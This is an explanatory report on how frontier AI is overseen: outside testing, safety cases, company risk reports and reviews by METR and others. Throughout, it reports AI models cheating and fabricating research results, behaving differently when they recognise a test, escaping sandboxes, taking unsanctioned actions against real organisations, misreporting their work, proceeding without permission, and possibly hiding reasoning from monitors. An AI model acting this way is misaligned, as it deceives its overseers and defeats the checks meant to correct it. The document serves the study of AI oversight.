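OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) disclosed the cheating. R&D World quotes it as admitting "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". METR also compared Sol with other models and showed that the cheating had undermined a widely used measurement. But METR's conclusion does not confirm OpenAI's threshold decision, because the card places Sol below the "High" level for AI self-improvement, whereas METR judged only that Sol fell below "Critical", the level above.

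### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a model passes all 100 independent runs of an evaluator's test. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this happening would be (1 − *p*)^100, which is just under 5% when *p* is 3%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3%, but not that it is zero. A model with a 3% failure rate would fail about 30,000 times in a million such tasks.

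When Apollo Research told Astra about the harm that inaccurate data would cause, the model falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. The upper limit on its falsification rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, or about 0.015% here, and more clean runs would lower it. This limit applies only to this task under these instructions.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. If it recognises half of the 100 runs as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 50 provide information about its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises to about 6%. If it recognises every run as a test, 100 clean results set no limit.

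Apollo Research found that Astra's written output mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The model may have recognised other tests without mentioning them. Partly because of these mentions, and partly because it had so little time, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

A model can recognise a test and still behave normally. In an earlier test, Apollo Research let GPT-5.5 believe that high scores might block its release, which gave it a reason to underperform. The model answered correctly anyway, although 52% of the samples showed signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. However, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports other experiments in which covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased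 when they added it.

A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that they were, the 29.2% figure would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves on real networks. But AISI pointed to earlier incidents in which other companies' models had described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted bounds.

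METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to hide them.

### Risks that arise before the final version

Evaluators usually receive the finished model or something close to it. Critics object that harm may already have happened by then, because staff may have used the model for weeks and developers run risky tests during training. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's own tests. A test of the final version would have come too late to prevent either company's incidents.

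Outside testing has itself caused such incidents. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's.

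One proposal is to test earlier and more often. In October 2024, AISI described a schedule that would include tests when a model in training overtakes the best existing one, and again after major updates or new tools. Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess training runs, with a third party reviewing the sensitive details and publishing only its conclusion. It acknowledges that this would work only if many developers took part. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before its staff may use them widely, but it runs those tests itself.

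The objection is weaker for misuse by the public, because evaluators most need to test the version people can use. It is largely right for training and internal use. METR accepts that tests before release cannot show whether models are simply getting better at evading a company's monitoring. Finding out would require deep access to internal systems, which evaluators working inside a developer might get.

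### Who carries the burden of proof

Some campaigners reject outside testing more completely. They argue that it lets a company proceed until someone else proves a particular model dangerous, when the company should have to prove its work safe. They also argue that the public wrongly takes a lack of alarming findings as reassurance, and that evaluators who depend on developers for access cannot press them hard. METR has acknowledged that its access to unreleased models encourages a cordial relationship with AI companies.

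Defenders of testing reply that the law sets this burden, and that if evaluators stopped work, companies could release their models just as freely and the public would know less. A law that requires independent tests also needs people who already know how to run them. Australia's government announced plans for such a requirement in November 2026, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The EU already has rules on external evaluators.

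This answers the claim that testing creates the problem, but not the worry that it gives false reassurance. AISI does not aim to declare any system safe, and trying would be unwise because a series of clean test runs cannot rule out rare failures. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of a legal power to access models among the gaps in UK law. The committee wants AISI to supply technical evidence and a separate regulator to decide whether to delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

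## Safety cases: a structured argument that a system is safe enough

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024).

A system card can report test results alone, but a safety case must also draw a conclusion and explain how the results support it. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, covers all of a company's models and sets thresholds in advance. A safety case covers one system, and must explain why following the framework keeps that system's risk acceptable, as well as show that the company followed it.

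### The parts of a case

The top claim is that the risk is acceptable, not that the developer ran a certain number of tests. In an illustrative case, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer then describes who can use the model, how they access it, and which safeguards are running.

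Sub-claims break the top claim into statements that reviewers can examine one at a time, and each sub-claim needs evidence, such as test results or expert opinion. The developer should also state its doubts, including its assumptions and its confidence in each claim. The last part is a list of conditions under which the case lapses and the developer has to write a new one.

The illustrative case is for a model available to anyone with a free account. Its developer argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and divides this claim into several "red lines", or dangerous abilities that the model lacks. The evidence includes the names of the experts who chose the red lines, the scripts for the tests and a report from outside red-teamers. The developer allows a margin for further training and for a year of improvements in prompting and software tools. Once the model's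 abilities exceed that margin, the case no longer holds. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be good enough for a real model.

Typically the developer writes the case, an independent reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Sometimes a regulator both checks the case and makes the decision. In some industries the developer starts the case before building anything and updates it for as long as the system is in use.

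### A small case on a misuse risk

Suppose a company wants to release a model that knows a lot of biology. The details below are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | For the next six months, releasing the model will not meaningfully raise the chance that someone with basic biology training turns a known pathogen into a weapon |
| Setting | Users reach the model only through an API and cannot retrain it; filters screen every conversation |
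| Sub-claim A | The filters cover every kind of help that such a novice would need |
| Sub-claim B | A novice cannot find a way past the filters alone |
| Sub-claim C | If an expert publishes a way past them, the company closes it before a novice could finish the work |
| Evidence | For A, specialists' list of the steps at which novices fail; for B, 500 hours of attempts by testers with basic training; for C, drills in which staff closed a planted jailbreak within three days |
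| Doubts | The specialists may have missed a step; criminals may be more persistent than testers; a real jailbreak may be harder to notice than a planted one |
| The case lapses if | A published jailbreak works for more than seven days, someone copies the weights, the company lets users retrain the model, or six months pass |

A system card might report a virology score, a filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests, and 500 hours of red-teaming. Readers would have to work out whether these results show that the model is safe enough. In a safety case for the same model, the company would have to explain why it can tolerate the 1% of harmful requests that get through. It might argue that a weapons project needs hundreds of answers, and that company staff would suspend the account long before it received that many. A reviewer could object that an attacker might spread the requests over many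 accounts, and the company would have to answer that objection.

The 2025 critics of OpenAI's o3 card were asking for this missing step.

The structure also helps a reviewer see which evidence matters most. AISI's specialists have found universal jailbreaks within hours, so the company can hardly argue that nobody will find one. This doesn't undermine sub-claim B, which concerns novices, but it means the safety case relies on sub-claim C to cover any jailbreaks that experts publish, and three-day drills are weak evidence for C.

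### How confidence combines

The top claim needs all three sub-claims to be true. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the reviewer's confidence in the whole argument is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. With ten such sub-claims it would be about 60%, so a long case can look thorough and still be weak. Independence matters fairly little with three sub-claims, because the total cannot fall below 85%, and it rises towards 95% if they tend to be true or false together.

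A reviewer can be more confident when a developer has two complete arguments and either would be enough. For example, the developer might argue that the model cannot give dangerous help, and also that the filters would block such help if it could. If the reviewer is 80% confident in each argument and the arguments are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the reviewer can be 96% confident that at least one holds.

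However, both arguments may depend on the same list of dangerous steps. The company tested the model's ability on those steps and built the filters to recognise them, so a step missing from the list would defeat both arguments at once. Suppose the list has a 90% chance of being complete. To keep each argument at 80% overall, each must hold with probability 8/9 when the list is complete. The chance that at least one holds is then:

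0.9 × (1 − (1/9)²) ≈ 0.89

The chance that both fail has risen from 4% to 11%. Confidence that at least one argument holds cannot exceed confidence in an assumption that both need. If an incomplete list is the only way either argument can fail, then both hold or both fail, and the second adds nothing to the 80% confidence that the first provides.

Extra layers of protection help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which means training and testing models in isolated environments.

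A system might be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so a 14% chance that the argument is wrong does not imply a 14% chance of disaster. But 14% is a lot of doubt when the limit is one in ten million per year. To stay within that limit, the annual risk in the cases where the argument is wrong would have to be below about seven in ten million, and the developer would need separate grounds for believing that.

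### Inability, safeguards and trust

Developers can argue that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it.

The inability argument is the easiest to test and the first to fail as models improve. Anthropic can no longer use it for known biological weapons, though it still relies on it for novel ones. Margins for future progress can also be too small, as AISI's mistaken prediction about its hardest simulated network suggests. The argument can also look stronger than it is if evaluators fail to elicit a model's full capabilities.

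A safety case based on safeguards can still hold if the model turns out to be dangerous. The invented biology case is an example. Whether such a case weakens as models become more capable depends on what the safeguards have to stop. Filters against human misuse seem to have improved along with the models, since AISI took longer to find a universal jailbreak. Guarding against the model itself is harder. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

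If a model has dangerous abilities and could get around its safeguards, the developer has to argue that it would not do so. This is the hardest claim to support. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence when a model often recognises that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra did. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous abilities.

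Good behaviour in one model is also weak evidence about its successor. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and that it continued tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release.

InfoCom reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, believe even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, a trust argument could fail even with perfect evidence about the model's intentions.

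### Published cases for frontier AI

Most published work on frontier safety cases consists of sketches and templates. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AISI made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. Its researchers later published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks, and a sketch of a "control" case, in which the developer argues that its safeguards would hold even if the model tried to undermine them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

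Google DeepMind researchers came closer to a safety case for real models in 2025. They tested whether current models could get around oversight and understand their own circumstances. They argued that a model that failed these tests would almost certainly be unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims. They found no concerning level of either ability. This is an inability argument, so it will hold only while models keep failing the tests.

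Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, the field that produced safety cases, criticize the AI versions. In AISI's cyber template, one claim, that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. The critics found the same gap in system cards, so the safety case format alone does not seem to guarantee that a developer will explain its reasoning.

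Feakins and colleagues more broadly criticize AI developers for tending to write a safety case after the model is finished and argue that it is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through careful choices throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the argument that it is safe. They think AI developers should likewise consider hazards when choosing training methods. Otherwise, the success of safety cases in other industries gives little reason to expect them to succeed in AI, because developers would not be using the same method.

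### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying safety cases at an earlier stage, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said that developers should need "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The proposal followed a summer of incidents in which agents escaped their restrictions. In August, OpenAI had kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements.

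OpenAI wants the documentation to be required, but would only ideally like it to meet the standard of a safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It accepts that safety cases for AI will be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems show new complexity at each level of capability.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a company's internal use of a model or its release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Many of them deal with the risk that training will teach a model to cheat or to hide what it is doing:

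- Staff and AI agents check the training data, and graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.
- Automated graders do not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it.
- Developers track whether models recognise tests, and set levels at which this blocks the run.
- Checkpoints from the run attack the sandbox so that staff can find and close its gaps.
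- Staff store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter later.
- Live monitoring can alert someone on call and pause the run automatically.

The organisational rules matter just as much for a safety case. As thezvi summarises them, staff record any dissent before a run, and the research lead, Head of Safety and Chief Scientist must all approve it. The documentation should describe the remaining risk. After a serious incident, the company should investigate the cause and publish its findings.

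These measures would supply much of the evidence for a good safety case, but the developer would still have to define "safe enough" and argue that the measures make a particular run meet that standard. thezvi welcomes the measures but doubts that carrying out all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it.

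The guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, since they apply while developers can still change the training. But Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, because choices in training affect how a model behaves in use. In its November account, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, which is a step towards connecting the stages.

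By December OpenAI wanted other companies to accept a similar burden. InfoCom reports a proposal by Altman and Brockman that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each set capability threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal does not settle who would enforce this or what role governments would have.

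It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. A developer could therefore pass a threshold, and need a new safety case, without outsiders being able to tell.

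### Who reviews them and what the public sees

OpenAI conducts its reviews mainly inside the company. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In its November account, OpenAI says only that it "may" take its decisions on each stage to the advisory group. The authors, reviewers and decision-makers all belong to OpenAI or sit on the board of its foundation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations test some of its safety claims from inside the company.

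Internal review works only if staff are willing to object. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed the researchers for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Outsiders cannot tell from the two statements which account is right. Whichever is right, a rule that staff should record dissents is of little use if they believe they could lose their jobs for dissenting.

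The public may see much less of a safety case than of a system card. OpenAI's September post contains guidelines but no completed case. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to be long, technical and partly confidential even when a regulator reviews them, which would make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the regulator is doing its job. They suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review cases, explain individual decisions or submit to audits themselves. Some critics would rather base public transparency on risk reports, which don't have to conclude that a system is safe.

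### Nuclear power, oil platforms and the Nimrod

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The regulator has to approve a case before it licenses the building or operation of a plant. Reviewers can therefore stop a project if its case is weak, a power that nobody has over OpenAI's training runs.

Safety cases spread to offshore oil after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen recommended that operators submit a safety case for every offshore installation, and UK regulations made this a legal duty in 1992. The reasoning was similar to that in other industries, where a company could comply with each design requirement under older rules without examining how the whole system might fail.

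Safety cases shift that work to the company, which usually knows its own system best. Buhl and colleagues think this suits frontier AI because the technology changes quickly, experts cannot yet say which precautions are sufficient, and only a few well-funded companies would have to comply. But a regulator has to judge each case individually, which takes time and makes decisions less consistent. A regulator that relies on the industry for its knowledge may also become too accommodating.

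The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft type. A defence ministry team was responsible for the work, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser.

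In the Nimrod Review of 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ endorsed the work when it should not have, and the ministry's team failed to supervise it properly. The case missed the serious danger that leaking fuel could reach a very hot air duct, which was the most likely cause of the fire.

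Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. People used the safety case to document what they already believed. The author, reviewer and decision-maker should have acted as independent checks, but they shared an assumption and all missed the fault. An AI company could make a similar mistake if everyone involved took months of use without incident as proof that a model was safe.

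### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Buhl and colleagues found "little empirical evidence" that safety cases work. They cite a 2021 paper by Ibrahim Habli, who also co-authored *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, so this view is not limited to opponents of the method. Practitioners, who are not neutral because they write and review safety cases for a living, mostly consider them effective.

Major accidents are too rare for accident rates to show quickly whether safety cases prevent them. Suppose an industry averages one disaster every 20 years and then introduces safety cases. Even if they had no effect, the chance of no disaster would be 61% over the next 10 years, 37% over 20 years and about 5% over 60 years. Smaller accidents are frequent enough for changes in their rate to show up sooner, but a fall in minor injuries doesn't necessarily mean that a catastrophe has become less likely.

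Comparisons before and after a new law also can't separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes made at the same time. After Piper Alpha, Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and strengthened its rules on fires and emergencies, so even a clear improvement would not show how much safety cases contributed. Evidence from single cases is skewed towards failures, because a safety case that fails may lead to a public inquiry, while one that prevents an accident leaves no event to investigate.

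For AI, the other industries mainly provide experience in writing and reviewing safety cases, but no measured reduction in risk that could be applied to a frontier model.

### Criticisms and replies

Confirmation bias is the most serious worry. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for their bad "epistemic effects" and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that good practice already requires developers to look for hazards first, gather evidence about them throughout development, and only then build the argument. They are defending safety cases done well, but the bias is strongest when a company has finished a model and wants to sell it.

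One remedy is to have someone write the opposing case. An influential 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This history does not settle whether an opposing case would help with AI, but requiring one would at least make someone responsible for finding faults. OpenAI's recorded dissents are a weaker version of this. thezvi would also give the board and technical staff a veto.

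Critics also complain that safety cases can become mere paperwork. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely confirms a decision people have already made, as in the Nimrod case. Bowen and colleagues, writing about AI evaluations, took British defence standards to mean that testing can stop once a developer has one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues call this a misreading, because the Ministry of Defence expects safety work to continue until equipment leaves service.

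Setting conditions under which a safety case lapses helps here, because the developer then has to reopen it. Buhl and colleagues add that templates can reduce the work, and that a company already managing its risks well should have little extra to do beyond documentation. But frontier companies release models quickly. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after its predecessor, which would have left little time to write a new case and have independent reviewers examine it properly. Reusing most of the old case would have been tempting but risky, because the new model behaved so differently.

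The remaining criticism is that words such as "adequate" and "unlikely" can hide a lot of doubt. Buhl and colleagues want developers to state how confident they are in each claim and in the whole argument. These figures are often little more than judgment, and a case full of precise percentages could mislead readers as badly as one with none. But readers can use them to test the argument. If a reviewer thinks 80% is more realistic than 95% for each of the three sub-claims in the biology case, confidence in the whole argument falls from 86% to 51%.

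## Regular risk reports on a whole company

A risk report estimates how much danger a company's AI poses at a particular time. Unlike a safety case, it can conclude that the danger is high. It also covers more than a system card, which describes one model at its release. A risk report covers all of a company's models, including those that only its staff can use, and the company's own conduct.

The wider coverage matters because a company's best models may be unknown to the public. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone who read only Anthropic's system cards would have had an outdated picture of what its staff were using.

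### The argument for risk reports

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, makes the case for preferring these reports in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. It wants each report to contain all the significant non-public information that would help a reader estimate the catastrophic risk a company poses now and in the near future. That includes misbehaviour by models, security breaches, how well the company kept its commitments, and what employees expect to happen. Report writers would also state which risks they lack the evidence to rule out, but they would not have to put a figure on the overall risk.

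Redwood Research argues for risk reports partly because it doesn't expect companies to write safety cases that hold up against the most serious risks, or to stop work when they can't write a good one. Pressure to make the company look good would add to the confirmation bias of the people writing the cases. People disagree widely about how risky powerful AI is, but a collection of evidence is useful whatever their view. Checking only whether a company followed its own safety policy wouldn't be enough, because these policies are weak and vague.

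An obvious objection is that this approach requires too little of developers. A developer that owes a safety case must justify going ahead. With a risk report, critics must find evidence of danger, and the company controls most of the places they could look. If the company avoids looking for danger, its report will contain little evidence of it, and politicians may see that as a reason to let the company continue.

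Redwood Research agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but doubts that a poor safety case would lead anyone to take strong action. It suggests including a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers can criticise it, and asks developers to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety. This answers only part of the objection, because a company that has stopped looking for problems can still produce a thin report, and readers would need someone with inside access to tell them so.

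Two further proposals address that problem. First, the company would publish a redaction policy allowing it to remove valuable technical secrets that have little bearing on risk, and possibly details that would be very dangerous in the wrong hands. If a redaction hid something important for judging the risk, the company would have to disclose that in the report. Second, outside reviewers without conflicts of interest would read the full version and state publicly whether the company had followed its policy and whether it had removed key evidence, even if the policy allowed it. They could also ask for more information and give their own view of the risk.

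Redwood Research uses "unconflicted" mainly to mean that reviewers don't work for an AI company and have no financial stake in one. They might also have to sign a promise not to take pay from any AI company for five years. The group isn't sure that such reviewers would be much better than a good internal safety team, but it thinks people outside can more easily criticise a company for rejecting a named reviewer than for how it staffs a team they can't see. Ideally, outside reviewers working inside the company would write the whole report, but the company might then discourage staff from sharing awkward evidence with each other, for fear that the reviewers would publish it.

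All this would be expensive, so the group suggests starting with pilots. The full version might begin once AI makes algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast. METR's November 2026 estimates suggest that Anthropic has passed that point, although METR measured growth in benchmark scores, which is not quite the same as algorithmic progress.

### Anthropic's reports and their reviewers

Anthropic's reports allow a partial test of these ideas. The company began with narrower reports on sabotage, the risk that a model would deliberately undermine the work or oversight of the people using it. The first was a pilot in summer 2025, and another followed on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Under its 2026 policy, the company publishes broader Risk Reports, with one issued for February and one for August.

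Anthropic disclosed in the August report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products, according to Benzinga (2026). It also said that its most concrete tests of research ability had begun to saturate, which made it less confident in its judgment of how much AI was speeding up its work. A company that wanted only to look safe would have had little reason to publish that. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of the exercise but found that the 186 pages contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic had no obligation to reveal. His praise assumes that the company did not leave out the worst information without saying so.

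METR has reviewed these reports since the pilot, usually with access to unpublished material. For the pilot, it received an unredacted copy, sample data from alignment tests behind the Claude 4 system card, and a draft critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR asked for more evidence during the review, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance by reasons Anthropic had stated publicly and confirmed that the public version marked them accurately, which is close to the check Redwood Research had in mind.

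The February 2026 Risk Report fared worse. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before automating all of it.

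METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests since the release of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. So Anthropic may have been right about the risk without having shown it, and readers learned this in May, well after the release.

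METR expected Anthropic to update the public report and wrote a second review to cover the changes. It told readers to prefer the original review, which assessed the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Otherwise, a company could fix the faults a reviewer found and leave no record of them.

The episode also weakens Redwood Research's claim that a risk report frees a company from arguing for safety. Anthropic still argued for safety in its February report, and the miscounted answer made its case look slightly better. The miscount may have been an innocent mistake, but calling a document a risk report evidently doesn't stop a company from writing it like a safety case. It also took an outside reviewer to bring the faults to public attention.

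A company can also withhold evidence by never putting it in the report, and a redaction policy would not address that. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in the February report, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and the staff survey. METR itself saw a draft internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

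### Two versions of the August report

METR reviewed two sections of the August report on very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, but it removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions during the company's check.

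To review the section on automated research, METR had the private version and a large amount of internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, while Anthropic had said it did not believe they had.

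Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Misjudging whether it has reached the threshold could therefore leave the company without precautions it had planned to have in place.

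The public and private versions gave different impressions of the speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up, but one smaller than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

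The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter, and the public wording did match Anthropic's best estimate. But someone who read only the public version could have believed that the company was safely below its threshold, while Anthropic privately thought it might be above it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Only someone who read both versions could have discovered the difference in wording.

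### METR's assessment of four companies

In these cases the company wrote the report and outsiders commented on it. In early 2026 METR instead wrote its own report on the risk inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March and deals with "rogue deployments", in which a set of AI agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

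Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

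METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They did significantly worse when a task called for strategic judgment or stealth. As for motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no egregious action aimed at gaining long-term power outside artificial scenarios. On opportunity, monitoring had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. METR based that judgment partly on a test one of its researchers ran inside Anthropic.

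METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company made stopping it a priority. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The Hugging Face breach in July broadly fits that forecast, although one incident is a weak test of it.

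Some of the evidence came from system cards, and the companies supplied some privately. METR counts incidents that the companies reported to it separately from those in system cards and other public reports. The companies also gave METR information about their models' architecture, from which METR concluded that none of their most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

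These two facts matter because monitors read a model's written reasoning. Monitors would catch much less if a model could plan at length without writing anything down, or had learned to write innocent-looking text. Evaluators who have only the finished model can look for indirect signs, as METR did by testing models with their reasoning turned off. The architecture settles more directly whether a model can plan at length without writing. METR relied on the companies' word about whether models had learned to write innocent-looking text.

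### What the companies could keep out

One weakness METR acknowledges is that any company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. A company with something to hide would have had the strongest reason to do so. Four companies appear in the report, but readers can't tell whether any others started and withdrew.

Participants could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it calls subjective. A number of interesting supporting details were removed without any note to readers.

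The need for good relations also influenced METR. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment, as most careful editors would. Its decision to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies hurts readers more, because a regulator who learns that the quality of monitoring varies will want to know which company's is worst.

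METR takes no payment from the companies, so its reviewers could probably pass a purely financial test for conflicts of interest. But they depend on the companies for access, which a company can refuse for the next review. Redwood Research's test would miss most of this dependence.

METR stands by its conclusions, and these limits are not evidence that anything it published is false. But companies have more reason to remove embarrassing facts than flattering ones, so the public report is probably less damaging to them than the evidence METR saw.

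### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second exercise covered only Anthropic and dealt with how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. This is one of three subjects that METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying at each developer. The other two are whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment and whether internal agents could get away with serious harm.

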